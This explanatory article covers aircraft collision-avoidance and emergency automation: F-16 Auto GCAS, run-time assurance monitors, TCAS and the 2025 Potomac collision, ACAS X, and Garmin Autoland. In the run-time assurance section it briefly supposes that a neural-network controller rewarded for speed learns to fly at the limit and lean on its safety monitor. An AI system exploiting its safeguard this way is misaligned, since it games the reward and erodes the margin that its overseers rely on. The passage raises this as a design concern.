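Published accounts disagree about when the system acts. Koltai, Ho and colleagues give the trigger as 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team designed it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. Most likely, 1.5 seconds is the earliest acceptable moment to act, and the finished system usually waits longer.

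In later test flights, according to Skoog, crews started with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduced it to three, two and then 1.5, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. The last development flight covered Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Its crew looked for unwarranted pull-ups at low level and flew typical F-16 accident profiles, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

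### Why the system cannot ask first

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s (about 490 knots) over flat ground. To keep the sum simple, ignore the time it takes to roll upright and build up to 5 g, and assume that the speed stays constant. About 1 g of the pull only supports the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upward. The radius of the curve is:

r = V²/4g = 250²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

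In a 30° dive at 250 m/s, the aircraft descends 250 × sin 30° = 125 m every second until it begins to pull up. The pull-up takes a little over three seconds. During it, the aircraft loses another r(1 − cos 30°), or about 210 m, where r is the radius of the pull-up.

If the pilot had to consent before the system took control, and had three seconds to respond, the response time Boeing assumed for MCAS, the aircraft would descend 375 m during the wait. The prompt would therefore have to appear 585 m above the ground, twice as early as pilots in the 1997 tests would accept. If the prompt instead appeared with 0.8 seconds left, the aircraft would have 100 m of spare height, and a pilot who took one second to agree would be too late. In either case, an unconscious pilot would not respond.

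Pilots can still consent before the dive by leaving the system on. A conscious pilot can also prevent an activation by pulling up first. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as activation approaches, and the pilot hears a warning before the system takes over.

The same calculation shows why time works better than height as a trigger. These figures allow for the changing angle between gravity and the flight path:

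| Dive angle at 250 m/s | Height lost in a 5 g pull | Further loss per second of delay | Height with 1.5 seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 43 m | About 90 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 125 m | About 400 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 217 m | About 1,075 m |

A recovery that always began at 400 m would be about right in the 30-degree dive, far too early in the 10-degree dive, and too late to avoid the ground in the 60-degree dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude. Its system has the automatic recovery but not the terrain scan, so it is simpler but suits fewer situations.

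### The rescue of May 2016 and the count since

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied country passed out in a hard turn while flying an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed the trainee three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

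The trainee regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin. The system allows this. In the 30-degree dive above, a 7 g pull would reduce the altitude lost from 210 m to about 140 m. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, told Airman Magazine that he could not tell at first whether the pilot or the software had saved the aircraft. He found out from the head-up display recording after landing.

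By the summer of 2016, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving four pilots. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She was announcing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on Israel's F-16s.

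The count comes from the company that sells the system, but it broadly matches the Air Force's own. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Nobody can prove that a pilot would have died without the system, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and the total has already passed that.

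The flight tests were also encouraging. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Statistically, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups, and the tests could cover only situations that the engineers had thought of.

### Crashes it did not or could not prevent

Some pilots died in aircraft that did not yet have the system. In November 2014, two months after installation began, an F-16 pilot became disoriented during an intercept exercise and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Less than a month later, another pilot died after losing his bearings while approaching a base in the Middle East. A pilot whom Auto GCAS saved that winter had known both men and wrote to AFRL that the system might have prevented their deaths.

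Auto GCAS is a software update, but older F-16s had analogue flight control computers with no software to update. Engineers first had to design digital processor cards for these aircraft.

No automatic pull-up can prevent certain other crashes. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) attributes the loss of an F-16C to a partial power failure. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that another F-16 crashed in September 2026 after a possible bird strike and that the pilot ejected. Auto GCAS relies on the aircraft still being able to make the climb it predicts, so the prediction is wrong if the engine or flight controls have failed.

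Auto GCAS cannot always save an aircraft, even one that is working properly. In the 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull that starts below 210 m is too late, however quickly the computer reacts. A pilot can get into that position by starting a manoeuvre without enough height or speed, or by flying into a canyon too narrow to turn around in. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. That figure applies to past types of accident and would fall if pilots flew differently because they had the system.

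### Trust and the off switch

According to Airman Magazine, a fully functional version of Auto GCAS existed in the early 1990s, long before the Air Force bought the system, but the programme then stopped. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, combined accident reports with records of hours flown. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

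Pilots had also resisted the idea fiercely, according to the slides *Distrust of Automation (2021)*. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. They also recorded the claim that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore presented Auto GCAS as an improvement for combat as well as safety.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. The absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust. They also valued the system's reliability in tests, the chevrons, and a recovery similar to the one they would have flown themselves. In a related survey of the test pilots, 65 per cent said the highest level of automation they would accept was level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts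 and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80 per cent gave the same answer.

These groups were small, and many of their members had helped to develop the system. Test pilots also knew its limits better than an ordinary squadron pilot would. Trust can also change with experience. Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights made between 2021 and 2023 with an optionally piloted aircraft. They described trust as shifting with conditions during normal autonomous flight, so a single survey would miss those changes.

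Too much trust could be as harmful as too little. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed Auto GCAS would always save them. The chevrons could encourage this by showing how much room remains before the system acts. A pilot who used them to fly closer to the ground would give up safety margin for performance, making an error in the map much more dangerous. Training pilots not to use the chevrons this way seems better than removing them, because without them the recovery would be more surprising.

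The pilot can turn the system off or override it. This makes no difference if the pilot is unconscious, provided the system was on. A disoriented pilot may fight the correct recovery because it feels wrong. But without an override, a healthy pilot would be helpless if the map or the position were wrong, as the Lufthansa crew nearly were when frozen probes caused their A321 to pitch down. Keeping the override is reasonable for an aircraft whose pilots often have good reasons to fly near the ground.

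The version Skoog tested also let pilots start the recovery themselves. A pilot who realises he no longer knows which way is up can press a control to have the autopilot level the aircraft. This option is for use before the danger becomes imminent, while the pilot still has time to choose.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is the best-known example of run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe three main elements: a monitor that tracks the aircraft and the commands it receives, a backup controller that can keep the aircraft safe, and a rule for switching between the primary and backup controllers. The primary controller is the person or software normally in charge, and its commands pass through unchanged as long as they are safe.

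The monitor has to treat a state as safe only if the backup controller can still prevent a collision from it. Checking whether the aircraft has already broken a limit isn't enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop.

A drone flying straight at a wall can stop in time only if its speed does not exceed √(2ad), where a is its braking deceleration in m/s² and d is its distance from the wall in metres. With braking of 5 m/s² and a wall 40 m away, the limit is 20 m/s.

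Simple formulas like this are hard to find for a fighter over mountains. A monitor can instead recalculate the backup manoeuvre during the flight and predict where it would take the aircraft, as Auto GCAS does. The prediction has to end in a state known to be safe, such as a hover for a drone or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Otherwise the monitor might avoid one hill by steering towards another just beyond the end of its prediction.

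Auto GCAS hands full control to a backup controller until the danger has passed, which suits a last-second escape. Some similar systems make smaller corrections by finding the safe command closest to the one the primary controller requested. This can feel less intrusive, but it requires more calculation.

### Putting limits on a learned controller

The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. This makes the method attractive for neural networks, including those that fly combat aircraft, because their behaviour is difficult to verify in advance. Engineers can check the monitor and the backup controller thoroughly without having to repeat that work each time someone retrains the network.

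Suppose a neural network is flying the drone at 18 m/s, 40 m from the wall, and keeps commanding an acceleration of 5 m/s² towards it. Ten times a second, the monitor works out whether the drone could still stop after following the next command:

| Next command | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.5 m/s | 38.2 m | 34.2 m | Allow |
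| Second | 19.0 m/s | 36.3 m | 36.1 m | Allow |
| Third | 19.5 m/s | 34.4 m | 38.0 m | Brake instead |

The drone stops 0.2 m from the wall. The network may have been badly trained, but the monitor prevented a collision without identifying the mistake.

The guarantee depends on accurate values for distance and braking. If the sensor overestimates the distance by one metre, the same drone hits the wall at nearly 3 m/s. If a heavier load reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it hits at more than 8 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety proof no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model, and that predictions become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they reach.

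Designers can add a margin, but the monitor will then intervene earlier and more often. The same trade-off applies to Auto GCAS and its 1.5-second budget. An independent sensor may help more than a larger margin, because no practical margin would have covered the 59-degree error on Ethiopian 302.

A learned controller can also come to depend on its monitor, much as a pilot might depend on the chevrons. If training rewards speed and the monitor prevents every crash, the network may learn to fly at the limit and rely on the backup controller to avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. In a 2025 AIAA white paper, a task force led by Hobbs still named safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in research on autonomous aircraft and spacecraft.

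The hardest dangers to guard against are those nobody specified. The drone's monitor would not stop it from hitting a person standing in front of the wall, because its rule covers only the wall. Auto GCAS likewise has no information about other aircraft, and Burns acknowledged that its pull-up could cause a mid-air collision. According to AFRL, mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses.

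AFRL developed a combined system that chooses an escape manoeuvre to avoid both the ground and nearby aircraft, and it completed a successful flight-test programme in 2017. Putting it into service required a fast, encrypted data link for the fighters to share their positions, but the link used in the tests was unsuitable. Airliners already exchange some of this information through TCAS, but their pilots fly the avoiding manoeuvre themselves.

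## TCAS and the 2025 Washington collision: a system that advises and leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot

Auto GCAS pulls up only in the last second or two, whereas the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before another aircraft comes closest. That normally gives an airliner's pilot enough time to fly the manoeuvre. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. TCAS had alerted the airliner's pilots to nearby traffic but did not instruct them to climb, because it does not issue that instruction near the ground.

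The 2025 Washington collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). TCAS was brought into airliners after an earlier collision, in 1986, between a DC-9 and a small Piper over Cerritos, California, which killed 82 people. Three years later the FAA issued a rule requiring the system. The full version, TCAS II, has been mandatory on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, according to Wagner's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026).

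### From transponder reply to advisory

A transponder is a radio that answers when a ground radar queries it. TCAS sends similar queries from the air to nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

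TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to get the time to closest approach. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 knots each close at 500 knots, so they have 40 seconds left at 5.6 nautical miles and 25 seconds at 3.5 nautical miles. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew at those two moments if the aircraft are also close enough in height. It alerts them earlier at cruising altitude and later near the ground.

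At 40 seconds the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic", a traffic advisory that means they should look for the other aircraft. At 25 seconds they get a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", and coloured arcs on the vertical speed scale show which rates to fly and which to avoid.

Time to collision is a poor measure of danger when two aircraft are closing slowly. Two aircraft 0.2 miles apart and closing at 10 knots would take 72 seconds to meet, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also alerts the crew whenever the other aircraft comes within a set distance.

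To choose between a climb and a descent, the software predicts how far apart each would leave the aircraft, and normally picks whichever gives more room. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS II never advises a turn because, as NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains, its bearings are too coarse to show which way the other aircraft is heading.

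### The cost of a slow response

Suppose an airliner is flying level when TCAS advises a climb with 25 seconds left. The pilot has to reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, by pulling up with an extra 0.25 g, about 8 feet per second squared. That takes about 3.1 seconds. If the pilot starts t seconds before closest approach, the height gained is:

h = v(t − v/2a) = 25 × (t − 1.55)

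A pilot who reacts in 5 seconds has 20 left and gains about 460 feet, while one who takes 10 seconds has 15 left and gains about 335. At these altitudes TCAS is designed to provide at least 350 feet of separation, so the slower pilot falls just short unless the other aircraft moves away too.

TCAS's designers assumed that pilots would take 5 seconds to react to an initial advisory, and 2.5 seconds if it later strengthened or reversed, since they would already be flying it. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault in only three seconds, though they had to diagnose it themselves, whereas TCAS gives them an instruction to follow.

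### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tu-154's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb instruction in the Tu-154 and a descend instruction in the 757.

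The Tu-154's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had coordinated the advisories correctly, but they could only help if both crews followed them. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, found that the international rules and the operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a pilot should do when an advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction. The same problem had arisen seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored an advisory to climb. About 100 people were injured in the last-second evasive manoeuvre.

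A controller can see traffic that TCAS does not take into account, so the controller's instruction may sometimes be better. But a crew that chooses between the controller and TCAS case by case can't know what the other crew will choose. International rules now give the resolution advisory priority. In its manual, PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, tells pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight.

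In 2002, TCAS software could reverse an advisory when one aircraft moved the wrong way, but it failed to do so when both aircraft descended at nearly the same height. The next version, 7.1, corrected this.

### How often pilots follow advisories

In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported how pilots near Boston had responded to advisories to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and as strongly as TCAS's designers had assumed. Another 63 per cent manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and the remaining 24 per cent manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

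These figures don't mean that most crews were in danger. Some of those who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that it was no threat. TCAS also issues many advisories in ordinary traffic. If an airliner climbs fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may respond to the climb rate because it has no data on the crew's plan to level off. Pilots who receive mostly unnecessary advisories have less reason to respond quickly, even when the danger is real.

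Airbus responded by letting the autopilot fly the resolution advisory. It had the function certified on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, the autopilot changes the vertical speed to the advised value and returns to level flight once the conflict is over. The pilots watch and can disconnect it at any time. If they are flying by hand, the flight director's bars show them the manoeuvre. A companion function reduces unnecessary advisories by slowing the climb or descent earlier before a level-off when traffic is nearby.

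This arrangement removes most of the delay and the risk of manoeuvring in the wrong direction, and the crew can still override it. They also lose little awareness, because they hear the advisory and can see the aircraft following it.

### The collision over the Potomac

American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet from Wichita, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant circling over the east side of the river. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the same bank on a published helicopter route, while an instructor tested its pilot on flying with night vision goggles.

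NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy described the radio exchanges to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ was circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The jet was 6.5 miles away, one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear of another aircraft by eye. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet.

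About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said the crew had the traffic in sight.

TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before impact, when the helicopter was about a mile away. The captain was turning onto final approach at about 450 feet, in gusty wind. The first officer had to check alignment, speed and another aeroplane taking off across their path. To find the helicopter, he would have had to look down at the traffic display, see a symbol showing it straight ahead and 200 feet below, then look outside.

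He would probably not have seen the helicopter, because for the next nine seconds it was among the lights of the city and barely moved in the windscreen. An aircraft on a collision course stays at almost the same bearing while it grows larger. According to research that the NTSB cites, by day and at a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance of spotting another aircraft reaches 85 per cent only 12 seconds before a collision. The jet's pilots pulled back on their controls about one second before impact.

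The collision happened at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's 200-foot maximum. Army crews had not been properly told how large the permitted altimeter errors were. But even the published route left little room beneath the approach to runway 33, and the FAA had never designed it to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. The NTSB named the route's position and the heavy reliance on visual separation among the main causes, and listed the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

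### Silence below 900 feet

TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. Its designers set these limits because aircraft waiting on the ground had been triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Like the designers of Auto GCAS, they gave up some protection to prevent nuisance activations. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of the original reason for the limits, but nobody lowered them.

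The change also affects what a pilot can infer from a traffic advisory. At 5,000 feet, if no resolution advisory follows, the threat has probably not become serious, but a pilot at 450 feet cannot assume this because the system no longer issues resolution advisories. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what altitude resolution advisories stop, and only one answered correctly. The traffic display shows "TA ONLY", but a pilot has to notice the label during one of the busiest parts of the flight and know what it implies.

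The crew's training also discouraged them from acting on the advisory. PSA's manual told pilots to look for the traffic and not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. That rule makes sense at higher altitudes, where a resolution advisory can still follow. Below 900 feet, it left the crew waiting for one that TCAS could not issue, though they could still abandon the landing. In a later simulator session, one captain looked for traffic for a few seconds, as the investigators had asked, found himself too high on the approach and abandoned the landing.

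The helicopter had no integrated alerting. Its pilots carried tablets that could have displayed the jet and issued an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But Army crews told investigators they did not watch the tablets while flying low along the river, and their helmets could not receive the sound. The application also turns off spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that when the alert would have come.

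A conflict alert did sound in the control tower. Conflict alerts had also been audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. By one estimate, 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and the tower's system makes the same sound whether a conflict is minor or urgent.

### What other equipment could have done

Since 2020, most aircraft in busy US airspace have had to broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second, a function called ADS-B Out. Receiving the broadcasts, called ADS-B In, is optional, and neither aircraft in the collision had it built in. NTSB investigators and Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with ADS-B In and with two versions of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

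| Equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts in the jet | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's position |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, present altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS II in the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near miss more than 65 per cent lower |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90 per cent lower |
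| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, jet's limits unchanged | Risk more than 50 per cent lower |

Wrong transponder settings kept the helicopter from broadcasting its position, so the simulated ADS-B alerts relied on ground stations, which track such aircraft by radar and rebroadcast their positions. An alert of "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" would have told the pilots where to look almost a minute before the collision, and before the most demanding part of the turn. They might still have missed the helicopter against the lights, so the simulation shows only that they would have had a better chance of escaping.

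The percentages apply to near misses, which the laboratory defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They are also based on the assumption that pilots follow every resolution advisory after five seconds, but few of the pilots near Boston responded that well.

A rough calculation shows how much the pilot's reaction time matters close to the ground. Suppose TCAS had advised a climb 15 seconds before the collision, while the jet was descending at about 550 feet per minute. A pilot who reacted in 5 seconds and then pulled up as in the earlier example would have passed about 270 feet above the collision point, and one who reacted in 10 seconds about 100 feet above it. Neither figure includes the time the engines need to build up thrust, so the slower pilot's margin could have been smaller.

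### Recommendations and the response

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations. In a letter to the FAA on 17 February, it asked for ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out (NTSB, 2026). It wanted traffic advisories to state the other aircraft's position and displays to show that aircraft's direction of travel. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready.

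The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it could lower the altitude limits, and to require the change only if the study found it safe. This caution seems right. Radar data show that helicopters on the two routes past the airport came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. Many of those pilots could probably see each other. If TCAS had issued a climb advisory to the airliner each time, crews would have abandoned many safe landings, and each abandoned landing puts an aircraft back into crowded airspace.

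The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport in March 2025, after an urgent NTSB recommendation. It also stopped using the runway involved in the collision while certain helicopter flights were operating. The agency was slower to change its position on equipment. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it had told the NTSB that existing ADS-B rules were adequate and that it would not pursue further requirements. At the NTSB's hearing on the collision, an FAA official supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must carry ADS-B Out.

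Congress spent most of 2026 considering two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act required ADS-B In much as the NTSB had recommended. The House's ALERT Act required some aircraft to have equipment "capable" of receiving the signals. The NTSB objected that this did not require the equipment to work, and that the bill left too many decisions to committees. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that committee leaders agreed on the civil rules in November but not on the military ones. The pilots' union wanted alerts built into the cockpit rather than on portable devices, a sensible demand given what happened to the helicopter crew's tablets.

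House and Senate negotiators reached a final deal on 7 December. Military proficiency flights will no longer qualify for the exemption that lets sensitive missions fly without broadcasting their position, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for ADS-B In. The bill still needed a vote when the deal was announced (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

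The military rule closes a gap, but it would not have changed this accident by itself, because the jet had no equipment to receive the helicopter's broadcast. ADS-B In would have helped the jet's pilots find the helicopter, but a basic ADS-B In display does not issue resolution advisories. Unless the FAA lowers the altitude limits, an airliner crew at 450 feet will still have to decide for themselves what to do about the traffic.

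### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS uses fixed rules and thresholds. ACAS X instead uses a table that engineers compute beforehand from a model of how two aircraft might move. The model gives a probability for each possible change over the next second. Engineers assign a large cost to a near miss, a small cost to an alert, and further costs to such things as reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the cheapest action in each situation:

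Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the lowest Q available in s′

Here s is the situation, including the height difference, the vertical speeds and the time left. The action a is either an advisory or no advisory, C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ follows. In flight, the software weighs several possible situations to allow for measurement errors, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

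Suppose a near miss carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert a penalty of 5. The numbers below are invented, but they show why ACAS X may wait in one encounter and alert immediately in another.

| Encounter | Cost of alerting now | Cost of waiting one second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the other aircraft turns away | 5 + 0.2% × 1,000 = 7 | 50% × (5 + 0.4% × 1,000) = 4.5 | Wait |
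| 10% chance that the other aircraft turns away | 5 + 0.6% × 1,000 = 11 | 90% × (5 + 1.5% × 1,000) = 18 | Alert |

In the first encounter, the overall risk of a near miss is 0.2 per cent whether the system alerts now or waits, but waiting has an even chance of avoiding an unnecessary alert. In the second, the other aircraft will probably keep approaching, and delaying the alert is worse than issuing it now.

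According to FAA studies cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa improves safety by 20 per cent and cuts alerts by 65 per cent. It can do both because its model separates dangerous encounters from harmless ones better than fixed thresholds do. But the balance between safety and nuisance alerts still depends on the penalties that people chose. If engineers raised the penalty for an alert from 5 to 20 in the second encounter, the total penalty would be 26 for alerting and 31.5 for waiting. The system would still alert, but its margin would fall from 7 points to 5.5, and the pilot would see none of these values in the cockpit.

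The ACAS Xa standard has existed since 2018, but no airliner uses it in service. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe. No US rule yet requires airlines to replace TCAS.

### Automatic in a drone, advisory in an airliner

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. It can also use a drone's own radar to detect aircraft without transponders. The drone can carry out a resolution advisory without waiting for its operator, whereas on most airliners a pilot flies the same kind of manoeuvre.

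The radio link is the best reason for the difference. If it adds two seconds to an operator's five-second response, the climb in the earlier example gains about 410 feet instead of 460. An onboard computer that starts the climb after one second gains about 560 feet. If the link fails, the operator can't respond. The operator also has less to contribute than an airline pilot, who may see the other aircraft through the windscreen or know that an engine is failing. The operator usually sees only what the drone's sensors detect.

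Bad data is a stronger reason than passenger injuries to be cautious about connecting TCAS to the controls. A pull of an extra 0.25 g is gentle, and an autopilot is less likely than a startled pilot to overdo it. The Japan Airlines passengers were hurt when a pilot manoeuvred abruptly. But if the other aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, TCAS can advise a climb towards that aircraft. A direct connection would let the error steer the plane without the pilot acting on it, so the system would need more thorough certification. Airlines would also have to modify many older autopilots.

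A pilot's judgement is a limited safeguard against bad advisories. Airlines train pilots to obey a resolution advisory immediately, with good reason after the Überlingen collision. A pilot who obeys without checking catches few bad advisories but still adds delay and possible mistakes. In cruise, Airbus's system, which responds automatically but lets the pilot override it, therefore seems better than leaving the whole manoeuvre to the crew.

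The case is less clear on approach, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other and a climb means giving up the landing. Pilots usually fly the last part of a circling approach by hand, so even an Airbus crew with the automatic function would have had to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

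## Garmin Emergency Autoland: landing without a pilot

Many airliners can land automatically. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight in 1965, and airlines now use the function mainly in fog. The crew still decides where to land and whether to continue. Garmin, an American avionics company, has built a system for smaller aircraft that also makes those decisions, so that a passenger can survive if the pilot collapses. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, although both pilots in the cockpit were conscious.

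### Automatic landing in airliners

Two radio beams from antennas near the runway guide the airliner down. The localizer beam shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glide slope beam shows whether it is above or below the approach path. A radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground, measures the last few metres of height so the autopilot can flare, or raise the nose to soften the touchdown.

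The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the standards for landing in very low visibility require two or three of each critical item, including autopilots, altimeters and navigation receivers. If one of three autopilots is faulty, the other two can override it and finish the landing. If an aircraft has only two and their outputs differ, both disconnect and the crew takes over, usually by climbing away for another attempt (a go-around).

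The crew also chooses the runway, sets the speeds, and lowers the flaps and landing gear. Hughes (2026) writes in *Landing a plane without training might just be possible. Here's how* that the set-up takes dozens of steps. Controllers also have to keep other aircraft away from the localizer antenna, where they can distort the beam. AIN's *FAA Warns Pilots* (2021) describes a crew that made an automatic landing in better weather in 2018 without telling the tower, and a departing aircraft disturbed the beam before the landing was complete.

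### From the red button to engine shutdown

A pilot or passenger can start Garmin's system by pressing a marked button. It also starts automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, after erratic flight if nobody responds, or after a long period without any pilot input. On the King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, a message appears when nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes. It turns amber with a chime a minute later, and the landing sequence begins 30 seconds after that, according to King Air Magazine. At 270 knots, the aircraft would have covered almost 100 nautical miles by then. A shorter wait would help an unconscious pilot sooner but would interrupt healthy pilots more often during quiet cruise flight.

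A loss of cabin pressure first triggers a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode. On a King Air above 20,000 feet, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where a pilot short of oxygen has a better chance of recovering. If the crew does nothing for a minute after the aircraft levels off, Autoland begins.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from Britain's aviation regulator, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe what follows:

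1. The system sets the transponder to the emergency code, 7700, and broadcasts a mayday call. It then flies straight for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, to give controllers time to move other traffic.
2. It ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is less. The ranking takes account of weather, wind, terrain and runway size. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach, and the system favours those with a control tower but avoids the busiest.
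3. It broadcasts the destination, the runway and the time remaining, and repeats this during the flight.
4. It flies to the start of the final approach and circles there if it has height to lose.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, follows the approach path by satellite navigation, and flares using the radio altimeter.
6. It brakes, holds the runway centreline, and stops. On the King Air, the engines shut down below 5 knots. A last message warns other pilots that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

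The flare shows why airliners carry spare altimeters. A textbook method ties the target descent rate to height. Suppose an aircraft is approaching at 54 m/s (105 knots) on a 3-degree slope, which means it is descending at 2.8 m/s. With height h in metres, the software could use:

target descent rate = h/3 + 0.5 m/s

The target descent rate equals 2.8 m/s at a height of about 7 m, so the flare starts there, and the wheels touch about five seconds later at a gentle 0.5 m/s. If the altimeter reads 2 m too high, the aircraft lands at 1.2 m/s. If it reads 7 m too high, the aircraft hits the runway just as the flare begins. These are not Garmin's numbers, but any automatic flare depends on an accurate height measurement.

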